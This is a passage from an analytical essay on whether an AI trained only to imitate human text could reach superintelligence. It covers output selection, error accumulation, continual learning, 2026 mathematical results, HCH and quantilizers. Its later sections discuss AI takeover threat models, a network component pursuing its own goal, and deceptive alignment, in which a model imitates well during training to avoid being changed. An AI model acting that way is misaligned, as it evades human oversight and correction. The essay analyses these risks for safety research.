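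Selecting the best answer does not change the network, so the next question of the same kind will again need a thousand draws. Developers can avoid this by training the network on the answers that passed. They can use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, because few of those answers are wrong and the network learns to write fewer wrong answers.

Training on selected answers can also let a model solve harder problems. In the earlier example, a solution with 20 unusual steps would take about 10^20 drafts. A problem with only three such steps takes about a thousand, so a developer can collect many solutions to easier problems and train the model on those. If this raises the chance of each unusual step from 0.1 to 0.5, a 20-step solution will take only about a million drafts. The developer can then collect some of these solutions and repeat the process. RL with checked answers works in a similar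 way, which is probably part of why it sometimes solves problems that the original model practically never did.

Feng and colleagues tested how much the selection matters. They had trained their eigenvalue network on 200,000 correct examples, and then used its answers to new matrices to train fresh networks, with up to 10 million examples. Without checking, the new networks were worse than the original, an effect known as model collapse. When a perfect verifier removed every answer that was more than 1 per cent off, accuracy nearly doubled. With 10 million examples, the verifier needed to reject only about half of the wrong answers for the new network to beat the original.

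Their theory explains why such a weak filter can be enough. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, they prove that the new model becomes perfect if the old model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the share of right answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones. Above that rate, the new model gets everything wrong. A verifier that keeps all the right answers and half of the wrong ones can cope with an error rate of up to 67 per cent. Below the threshold, right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering, and the new model learns the majority answer, much as a low temperature picks out the majority view in a mixture of authors. Real tasks with limited data don't show such a sudden jump from perfect to useless.

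Tang and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in a much larger model. After the first stage of RL, they had their trillion-parameter model solve each training problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution and removed the parts that the model judged redundant. They then trained the original base model to imitate these solutions. It scored 88.1 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 84.2 per cent for the model that had written them, because it copied only that model's best work.

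Neither network in that comparison was a pure imitation oracle. The training text came from a model and was selected using checks against known answers, so it contained information that no person had written down. The loss function was the same as in ordinary imitation, so the loss alone can't show whether a system is pure.

Human text is partly the result of selection too. Mathematicians publish the proofs that survive checking and discard most of their failed attempts, and engineers write more about bridges that stand than about sketches they abandoned. A pure oracle benefits from this checking, but only from what people had done and written up by the time its training data ended.

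## Long tasks and learning after training

An oracle that answers single questions well may still fail at work that takes weeks or years, such as writing a large program or developing a new field of science. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that small errors accumulate over a long text until it goes wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a network whose parameters no longer change can't learn on the job as people do.

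### How errors accumulate

LeCun supposes that each new token has some probability e of leaving the set of texts that could still end in a correct answer. If these errors are independent and the model can never undo one, a text of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance that a text contains no errors is 90 per cent for 100 tokens, 37 per cent for 1,000 and 0.7 per cent for 5,000. With a tenth of that error rate, a text can be only ten times as long and equally reliable. At a seminar in September 2025, LeCun called models that write one token at a time "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. An April 2026 report from Brown University describes him as still seeing language models as essentially a dead end. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion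 to build systems that learn from video and other kinds of data.

Robots that copy an expert's actions have the same problem, and in 2010 Ross and Bagnell calculated how bad it can get. Their imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wrong too. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most about T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and the imitator never recovers, it gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. An imitator that recovered at once would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

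This quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss language models use. If the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies, one of which is the teacher's, and sees n complete demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between the imitator's complete runs and the teacher's. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. It can still matter indirectly, because the demonstrations have to be as long as the task, and few people publish a complete record of a year's work.

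A similar calculation works for language models. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between human texts and the network's texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over human text. If the network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by d per token, the total after n tokens is n × d. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the two can differ in the probability of any outcome, such as a text containing a false step. The limit is

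√(n × d / 2)

At d = 0.0001, the difference is at most 16 percentage points for texts of 500 tokens and 50 points for texts of 5,000. The limit reaches 100 points at 20,000 tokens, so the formula puts no useful bound on longer texts.

For the ideal predictor, d is zero, so no error accumulates, however long the text is. Its texts contain human mistakes, but they don't become less human as they get longer. LeCun's argument is therefore about how closely trained networks approximate that predictor.

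### Whether errors are fatal

As Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the algebra in LeCun's argument is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent and impossible to repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds the last assumption into its definition of success. It measures the distance between the generated text and a correct one, and assumes that adding more tokens can never reduce this distance. That assumption suits a password, where one wrong character makes the whole password wrong, but not a calculation in which the writer notices a slip two lines later and corrects it.

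Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the network can recover from errors. Suppose the network goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. In the long run it is wrong for 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 per cent, of the time, whether the text has 5,000 tokens or 5 million.

A network can learn to recover from mistakes by imitation because people make mistakes in writing and then correct them. One contributor to the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* expects grammar to stay correct at any length, since the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. The contributor expects more trouble with scientific papers, because scientists do most of their thinking in private and the published text shows few corrections. In a chess game, the older model GPT-4 played good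 legal moves for a long time and then lost track of the board. It proposed three moves, all illegal, although the prompt had told it to check its moves.

Studies have reached different conclusions about how reliability falls with length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that correctness depends on a small number of important tokens. If only 20 decisions matter in a text of 5,000 tokens, an error rate of 0.001 leaves a 98 per cent chance of getting them all right. But *LongProc* (2025) found that models following long procedures generally made more errors per entry as their output grew, which is worse than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks with one right answer, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than exponentially.

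Newer systems can complete far longer tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Some of those tokens probably went into separate attempts. But if each token had an independent 0.001 chance of a fatal error, even a single attempt of 100,000 tokens would succeed less than once in 10^43 tries. To succeed on 372 of 4,000 problems with attempts of that length, the model would need an error rate about 40 times lower or have to repair nearly all of its errors.

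That is strong evidence against accumulating error as a limit on language models in general, but weaker evidence about pure imitators. Reinforcement learning trains a network on its own text, including text that has started to go wrong, while next-token training uses only text that people wrote. A pure imitator's errors may therefore build up sooner. Roboticists deal with this by asking the teacher what to do in the situations the imitator gets into. People could similarly write good continuations for texts where an oracle has made mistakes, and the oracle would still be imitating only what people wrote.

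### Copying someone who is learning

Even an oracle that stayed coherent throughout a long project would finish it with the same parameters, or weights, it started with. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that this is a serious limitation, because "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". His examples of continual learning are a game-playing program that goes from random moves to mastery and a 15-year-old who spends twenty years becoming a leading expert, both of which involve more than keeping track of new facts.

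Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict the moves of a deep Q-network, a program that teaches itself Atari games by trial and error. The transformer trains on a record of a million steps, from the program's first random moves to skilled play. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the record for another ten million. Byrnes expects it to play at a level it has seen, but not to keep improving and find strategies the program never used. The program improved because a learning rule kept changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the temporary activity in its layers.

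Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could identify the program's learning rule and run it. Real developers could also run such a rule, but he thinks the improvement would then come from the rule, not from imitation. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after their first month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand students could explain category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but in his view it could not invent a new field.

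He illustrates this with a second thought experiment. Suppose developers remove everything related to linear algebra from the training data and train a language model on the rest. They then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can read while it answers. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not extend the theory or solve hard problems that are not in the textbooks. Linear algebra is a web of concepts such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors, and most sentences in a textbook connect one unfamiliar concept to another. A student spends weeks getting used to them, and her brain changes as she does. The model has to make sense of the whole web again for every token it writes. Nobody has run this experiment.

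The number of layers in a network limits how long a chain of new concepts it can work through in one pass. Suppose a network has 100 layers and needs five of them to understand one new concept in terms of earlier ones. It can then work through a chain of at most 20 concepts in one pass, no matter how many textbooks are in its context.

### Carrying results forward in writing

Critics reply that a language model can spread its work over many passes. It can write down what it has worked out, so that the first layer of the next pass can read a result produced by the last layer of an earlier one. The number of layers then no longer limits the total number of steps, although each token written this way carries little information, at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

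Byrnes answers that if no textbook can teach such a model eigenvectors in one pass, the model's own notes can't either, because they are just more textbook material. He compares the model to a series of intelligent adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom spends one hour trying to invent it and leaves notes for the next. He expects them to fail, because an hour is too short for anyone to absorb the earlier notes and go beyond them.

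The disagreement is over whether a written explanation can make a late concept in the chain usable to someone who hasn't learned the earlier ones. Sometimes it can. A student can test whether a vector is an eigenvector of a matrix by multiplying the two and checking whether the result is a multiple of the original vector, without knowing why eigenvectors matter. But choosing which new concept to define next probably takes the deeper understanding that Byrnes has in mind. One of his critics concedes that current models are bad at writing explanations for their own later use, and doubts that next-token training alone would teach them to do it well.

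For ordinary jobs, notes may be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model write two kinds of notes after each task: short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, a model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill the other half in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then the developers may have a better model that can take over the memories and compress them. It also distinguishes having the right information from becoming more intelligent, which under this plan happens only when a new model replaces the old one.

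Byrnes would say that this solves the easier problem. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up any fact about pulsed lasers, but he would need years of study to understand it. A model trained on human text is rarely in his position, because it already understands nearly every field that people have written about. It would be in his position only when its work had moved far beyond those fields.

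### Changing the weights without leaving imitation

The developers could also update the model's weights. In the linear algebra experiment, they could train the model on the textbooks with the usual next-token loss. The model would remain a pure imitation oracle because people wrote the textbooks, and it would presumably learn the subject as existing models did.

This works only if someone has already written the textbook. A model that is inventing a field has only its own drafts to learn from, and these add nothing by themselves. If it draws texts x from its own distribution q and trains on them with cross-entropy loss, the average change to its weights is proportional to

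Σ q(x) × ∇log q(x) = ∇ Σ q(x) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The network already matches its own distribution, so on average it has nothing to correct. To make progress, something has to select the better drafts. Byrnes expects errors to build up unless that selection has some contact with the truth, and if the contact comes from outside human text, as with a proof checker, the system is no longer pure.

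Others accept much of this but attribute the problem to the transformer. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could copy a learner, so his argument can't apply to all imitation. A different kind of network could keep a large internal state, and developers could train it by prediction alone to update that state as it reads, the way a learner would. One of Byrnes's critics tried this on a very small scale with a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state. The network learned to imitate a standard method for finding out which of several slot machines pays best. Its training covered only 50 rounds of play, but it continued to learn successfully up to the hundredth round.

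Finding the best slot machine requires no new concepts, so this shows little more than that a frozen network can imitate a simple learning rule. Byrnes agrees that a network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate the changing weights of another, but he doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would be practical to run. He is also sceptical of research on algorithm distillation, in which a transformer learns from records of other programs improving at a task. In the papers he has read, the transformer may have learned only the good strategies that appear late in the records.

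A cleaner experiment would cut off the records while the other program was still improving. If the transformer kept improving past that point, as the program did, it would have learned how to learn. That result would refute Byrnes's claim for small tasks, though probably not for a century of science.

### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes also offered some evidence from existing models. He wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. One would expect this if models can only recombine concepts from their training data.

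Much larger achievements soon followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics. In September, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The 372 results followed in October. Only 21 per cent of them are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, so most could not have come from searching for a single exception.

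The best example of a new idea from a model may be the proof of the local smoothing conjecture that OpenAI's models produced in October. The conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. Specialists had worked on the problem for 35 years without finding such an equation. Still, building an auxiliary equation is a familiar technique in this field, so it isn't obvious that the proof shows a new way of thinking, even though the equation is new.

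In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Earlier in the year, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that mathematicians have so far found neither in the proof, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue.

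It is hard to be sure, because the proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and nobody has read it all. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". New concepts can also be easy to miss in shorter proofs. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* criticizes one of OpenAI's papers for spending pages on routine preparation and introducing its central idea deep in the text without comment. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which outside experts still have to turn into understanding.

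The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that these don't. Their definition concerns what people gain from a proof, not what a model can invent, which is the subject of Byrnes's claim.

His observation about conceptual frames may therefore still be true, but it now supports a weaker conclusion. A model that is poor at inventing new ways of thinking can apparently still solve problems that people who are good at it could not. Many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to require a deep new insight, but mathematicians have so far recognised none in the solution.

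The Riemann proof is also evidence that a system can complete a very long project by relying on written notes. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, far more than would fit in a context window of a million. Much of the work must have built on results that were no longer in the window. This is easy in Lean, because anyone can use a proved lemma without understanding its proof. Byrnes's objection to notes is much weaker when each note is a result that a checker has confirmed. Few other subjects have notes of that kind, and Byrnes stresses that people did mathematics for thousands of years without proof checkers.

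None of these systems was a pure imitation oracle, so their results are evidence about language models in general and only indirectly about imitation.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think that rewards and experience were bound to be necessary. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data contain no undiscovered theorems and that developers have already used most of the best human data. They also doubt that human judgement can replace experience. If a person grades an agent's plans before anyone has tried them, the agent cannot learn strategies that the grader underrates. They want agents to act over months or years and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores.

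In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment from Yudkowsky that fits this view. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

A defender of the pure oracle can answer that experience can come through text as well as through rewards. Much of human text records experience, including experiments whose results surprised the people who ran them, and people can keep adding to it. A user can ask the oracle which experiment to run, have a laboratory run it, and put the result in the next prompt. When the laboratory publishes, its report can go into the training data of the next oracle, so people and oracles together learn from the world even though each oracle learns only from human text.

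This reply shows that an imitator's knowledge need not stop at one date, but the imitator would still learn only as fast as the people involved could work. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment completes 12 rounds a year, while AlphaProof learned from a hundred million generated proofs. The oracle may choose better experiments than a person would, and so need fewer, but it would still depend on people to run them, notice which results matter and record them.

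## Which kinds of superintelligence an imitator could have

Whether a pure imitation oracle could be superintelligent depends partly on the definition. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a mind that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. One narrow skill is not enough, and in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, Bostrom notes that calculators and chess programs each already beat people at one.

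Later definitions are about equally broad, but they differ on which people the system has to outperform. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had compared it with the best human brains in practically every field. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean each person separately or everyone together. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* clearly means everyone together, since it requires the system to outperform collective human expertise.

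The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the most concrete standard. By this standard, a superintelligence should reliably do better on virtually any task than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that task alone with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with newer technology they might first build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

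Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on his book. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The post compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

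### A million copies of one researcher

Suppose a network imitates a good researcher perfectly, so that it writes what she would write in any situation. Its operators can run it on more computers and on faster ones. A million copies at ten times human speed do ten million person-years of work a year, although no copy is cleverer than she is. If the group in Genewein and colleagues' standard has 30,000 experts, its ten years of work come to 300,000 person-years. The copies would do that much work in 11 days.

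Two of Bostrom's three forms describe such a system, so by that definition it can be superintelligent without any new kind of thinking. Genewein and colleagues agree that it would be hard to call millions or billions of fast, human-level systems anything less than superintelligent. They also point out advantages that no human workforce has. Operators can teach one copy a skill and then duplicate it, memories included. A manager could talk to every worker, so fewer layers of management would be needed. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, while starting 18 times as many copies might take hours or weeks.

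Others would call this only a large workforce. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubts that speed in itself is an advance in intelligence, since running enough computers in parallel can always provide more. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that numbers help much either, arguing that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's own count, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much.

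If that count is right, adding scientists achieves almost nothing. But other commenters reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. One, who had worked on the material graphene, describes a simple first experiment, a much harder second one and a third that was harder still. If they are right, extra researchers do help, but each one adds less than the last. The copies would face the same hard problems as everyone else, so their ten million person-years would probably produce much less than one might expect.

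Some work also can't go faster. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly that faster thinking soon has to wait for slower processes. For example, a ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. At ten times human speed, the thinking would take 0.6 years and the project 4.6, so it would finish only about twice as fast. Even if the thinking were instant, the experiments would still take four years, and the project would fall well short of Genewein and colleagues' tenfold standard.

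The copies also resemble each other more than people do. They share misconceptions, so a vote among a million of them may be no more reliable than a vote among a few different people. An oracle that learned from many authors can reduce this problem by imitating a different person in each copy. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far one model with many prompts can gain the benefits of a diverse team. If Byrnes is right that a network with fixed weights can't learn on the job, the copies would understand no more after years of work than when they started.

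The million copies therefore seem superintelligent only for some problems. They could do in days what a whole field does in years if the work can be split into parts and doesn't require waiting for anything in the physical world. On a problem that one mind has to work through, they are just a faster version of the researcher they imitate.

### Dividing a problem into human-sized parts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed organising such copies in a scheme called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A simulated person has a limited time to answer a question but can send smaller questions to other simulated people, who can do the same, forming a tree. The system remains a pure imitation oracle, because every message in the tree is a prediction of what a person would write, and the program that passes the messages along adds no information.

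If everyone can ask ten questions and the tree has six levels below the top, it contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111 people

If each works for an hour, together they do about 550 years of full-time work. At ten times human speed, each of the seven levels needs six minutes, so the answer could arrive in about 42 minutes. The person at the top reads only ten short reports.

Mistakes can spread quickly through such a tree. Suppose each person makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time and needs all ten reports to be right. With two levels below the top, the final answer is right 33 per cent of the time, and with three, about once in 70,000 tries. Each person could instead put every question to three others and take the majority answer. If mistakes were independent, the full tree would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, but it would need 754 million simulated people. Copies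 of one network don't make independent mistakes, so the real error rate would be higher.

The deeper objection is that some hard problems may not divide into parts that a person can handle in an hour. Searching a million documents for a fact clearly divides this way, but inventing a field of mathematics may not, because someone has to understand many new ideas at once to see which one should come next. Byrnes raises the same objection with the example of people trying to invent linear algebra in one-hour shifts.

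A defender of HCH can answer that people can carry out any computation they know how to write down, since each of them can do one small step. They could run a chess engine by hand this way and beat the world champion without understanding the moves. But at one step per second, the whole tree of 1.1 million people does about four billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds, and somebody must already have written the engine. HCH can be more useful than a computer only if the people in it use judgement, and nobody knows how well the judgements of people across a tree combine.

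A fixed tree may not be the best arrangement either. Michael Cohen, who proposed a similar system in his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, prefers a flexible organisation in which some of the imitated people manage the others and can change who talks to whom. Human institutions solve many problems that way, and the arrangement lets people work on one question for longer than an hour. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of human-level systems could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

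### Quality and breadth

A perfect imitation of one person can't be a quality superintelligence, because it has no ability that the person lacks. An ideal predictor of many people may contain knowledge that none of them has, but imitation can keep that knowledge out of its answers. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* gives the example of a system used to trick someone into opening a fraudulent email. Suppose the system can predict perfectly how the target would react to any message. If it is built to get the email opened, it can test messages on its model of the target. But if it is built to imitate a human fraudster, it writes what the fraudster would write, and the fraudster is much worse at predicting the target's reactions.

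Genewein and colleagues discuss a more general limit, the "abstraction barrier". On this hypothesis, systems that learn mainly from human ideas can recombine those ideas but can't form basic new concepts from raw observations. If so, a single system might stay near human level no matter how large it became, although a group of such systems could achieve more than any group of people. That would rule out quality superintelligence, but not the speed or collective forms.

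Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". A million imitated researchers working on AI, for instance, might design a system that thinks better than any person. But that system would probably not be a pure imitation oracle, and its abilities would be evidence that imitators can build such a system, not that they can think that well themselves.

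A single copy could most plausibly exceed every individual in breadth of knowledge. Nobody is an expert in law, chemistry and medieval history, but an oracle that imitates the leading expert in each field has all of that knowledge in one network. If there are 1,000 fields, there are 499,500 pairs, and for most pairs hardly anyone knows both fields well. Many of these pairs may still lead to discoveries like the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

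Sources differ on how to classify such a system. It easily meets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. In *Keep the Future Human*, a system that autonomously does roughly all intellectual work at expert level or better is full AGI, one level below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues write that expert performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though a weaker form than the one they define.

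The disagreement is partly about words, but whether the oracle could outperform a team of experts is a substantive question. For any question within one field, the team includes someone at least as good as the oracle. The oracle has an advantage on questions that cross fields, because it doesn't need to find the right colleague or explain the problem to her. Members of a good team can reduce this advantage by talking to each other. Breadth alone therefore makes the oracle more capable than any individual, but probably not more capable than all the experts together.

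### Whether an imitator would seize power

What a system can do is a separate question from what it would try to do. A million fast copies of an ordinary person could be very dangerous if they wanted power, while a far more intelligent system might not seek it. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested recording households of people working at a computer, training a system to imitate them, and using many fast copies to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. He expected this to be fairly safe.

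Cohen and Hutter later defended that view by arguing that an imitator that seized power would be imitating people poorly. If so, better training makes an imitator safer, because its behavior becomes more like a person's. They think better training has the opposite effect on advanced agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without putting the same burden on imitators.

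One objection is that real imitators are imperfect. Christiano's essay "Against mimicry" describes a robot that imitates a human piling up blocks but can reproduce only the piles that collapse. The example shows that a system unable to match people exactly may copy the wrong part of their behaviour. Cohen replies in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good approximation of ideal prediction would still learn every human ability it can.

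That reply doesn't cover rare actions that no person would take. If a network gives such an action a probability of one in a million, its expected loss rises by only about a millionth, so training barely corrects the error. A million copies that each make a hundred decisions a day would take such an action about a hundred times a day. Many of these errors could do damage, but taking over the world would require a long series of them that all served the same plan, which is very unlikely to happen at random. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore a better reason to rule out a takeover than to rule out accidents.

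People may also behave badly in situations they have never faced. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, but that record doesn't include anyone with a million loyal copies of themselves. Critics of *Just Imitate Humans?* asked what would happen if imitated people worked out what they were, or noticed that their childhood memories were invented. They might panic, and some of those who managed other imitations might develop ambitions to reshape the world. Cohen replied that the question is whether the real people would do this in the same position, and thought that well-adjusted people wouldn't end up killing everyone. That is plausible, but there are few historical examples of people with unlimited power behaving well.

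Cohen's design includes a safeguard for unfamiliar situations. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the real people do. If the expected gain in information is above a threshold ε, it hands the decision to them. Otherwise it imitates them, and the divergence between its behaviour and theirs is then less than

ε / w

where w is the probability that the system currently gives to the correct model of the people. With ε at 0.001 and w at 0.1, the divergence stays below 0.01. This is a strong guarantee, but it requires real people to keep up with the system. A critic pointed out that they could never read everything that much faster imitations had read. Cohen then withdrew the suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from textbooks, though he thought that people who reviewed only the last hundred or so steps could still guide them through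 most other work. The safeguard therefore works best for imitators that stay close to human speed, which are also the least like a superintelligence.

### A predictor with aims of its own

The remaining objections concern the network itself. Even if the people it imitates are harmless, some part of the network might pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer several versions of this worry.

The first argument, which Cohen and Hutter take from Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the network that makes those choices would then have a goal, accurate prediction, and taking control of the world's computers first would help it achieve almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part only needs to model how its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. None of its past choices visibly affected the outside world before the calculation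 finished. A model that covers only effects within the calculation is simpler and fits its experience equally well, so training should favour it.

A second version comes from David Krueger, another AI researcher. "Do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would, with all their habits and limits", so a network might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter answer that the data quickly rule it out, because no person in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure they finished a task. Krueger found this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, he suggests that a neural network may suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the ways in which human planning is limited, and that it could be dangerous in between.

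The third version is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Part of the network has its own long-term goal and understands that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training won't change it, then acts on its goal once people rely on the system. Cohen and Hutter object that this part would do almost nothing useful during training, because another part has to work out what a person would write and the scheming part only approves the result. A component that always approves would do the same job, so training should gradually replace the schemer or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. It is weaker, for example, if the same parameters do both the predicting and the scheming.

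They also consider a network that comes to predict a story about a superintelligent AI. Its output would describe the AI's actions, but they think this is harmless because the story's human author doesn't know how to take over the real world and can't write a plan that would work. This argument depends on the network writing no better than a human author. It no longer holds if a user finds a prompt that makes the network write better plans than any person's.

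### What stronger selection costs

The same trade-off appears when operators choose among the oracle's outputs. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented a way to measure it. Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action may find one that makes a fortune by crashing the market.

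Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution p of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to p. Each action that remains becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. For any harm with a cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

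Σ p_q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

where p_q is the new distribution and both sums run over all actions. At q = 0.01, for example, the expected harm is at most a hundred times what it would be if the system simply imitated people. The operators don't need to know in advance what the harm might be, which is the main attraction of the method.

Suppose a human-like action causes a disaster once in a million times, and that the quality of actions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Stronger selection then has these effects:

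| Share of actions kept | Average quality | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain imitation) | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top tenth | 126 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top hundredth | 140 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top thousandth | 151 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top millionth | 174 | No useful limit |

Each further tenfold increase in selection adds less quality than the one before, but always makes the guarantee ten times weaker. The last column shows the worst case, in which the scorer rates the disastrous actions above nearly all the others. If disasters are unrelated to the score, selection doesn't make them more likely. But they may be related. In the stock market example, a scorer that counts only profit may rank a reckless trade first.

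Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An output can be chosen only if the oracle generates it, so picking the best of n outputs makes any particular output at most n times as likely. The guarantee also depends on how well the oracle imitates people. If its errors have raised the chance of disaster to one in a thousand, keeping only the top thousandth of its actions gives no assurance against disaster.

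Selection at every step weakens the guarantee much faster. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen is enthusiastic about quantilizers but notes that the method covers single actions, and he would like to extend it to several in a row. If an operator keeps only the better half of the options at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Keeping the top tenth at each step raises that to 10²⁰. The same selection let a step-by-step checker find a 20-step solution in about 200 draws instead of 10²⁰. The lost guarantee may hardly matter for a mathematical proof, because a proof that passes the checker is unlikely to hurt anyone. With a 20-step plan to reform an economy, though, the operators would have to rely on the scorer to recognise every serious harm.
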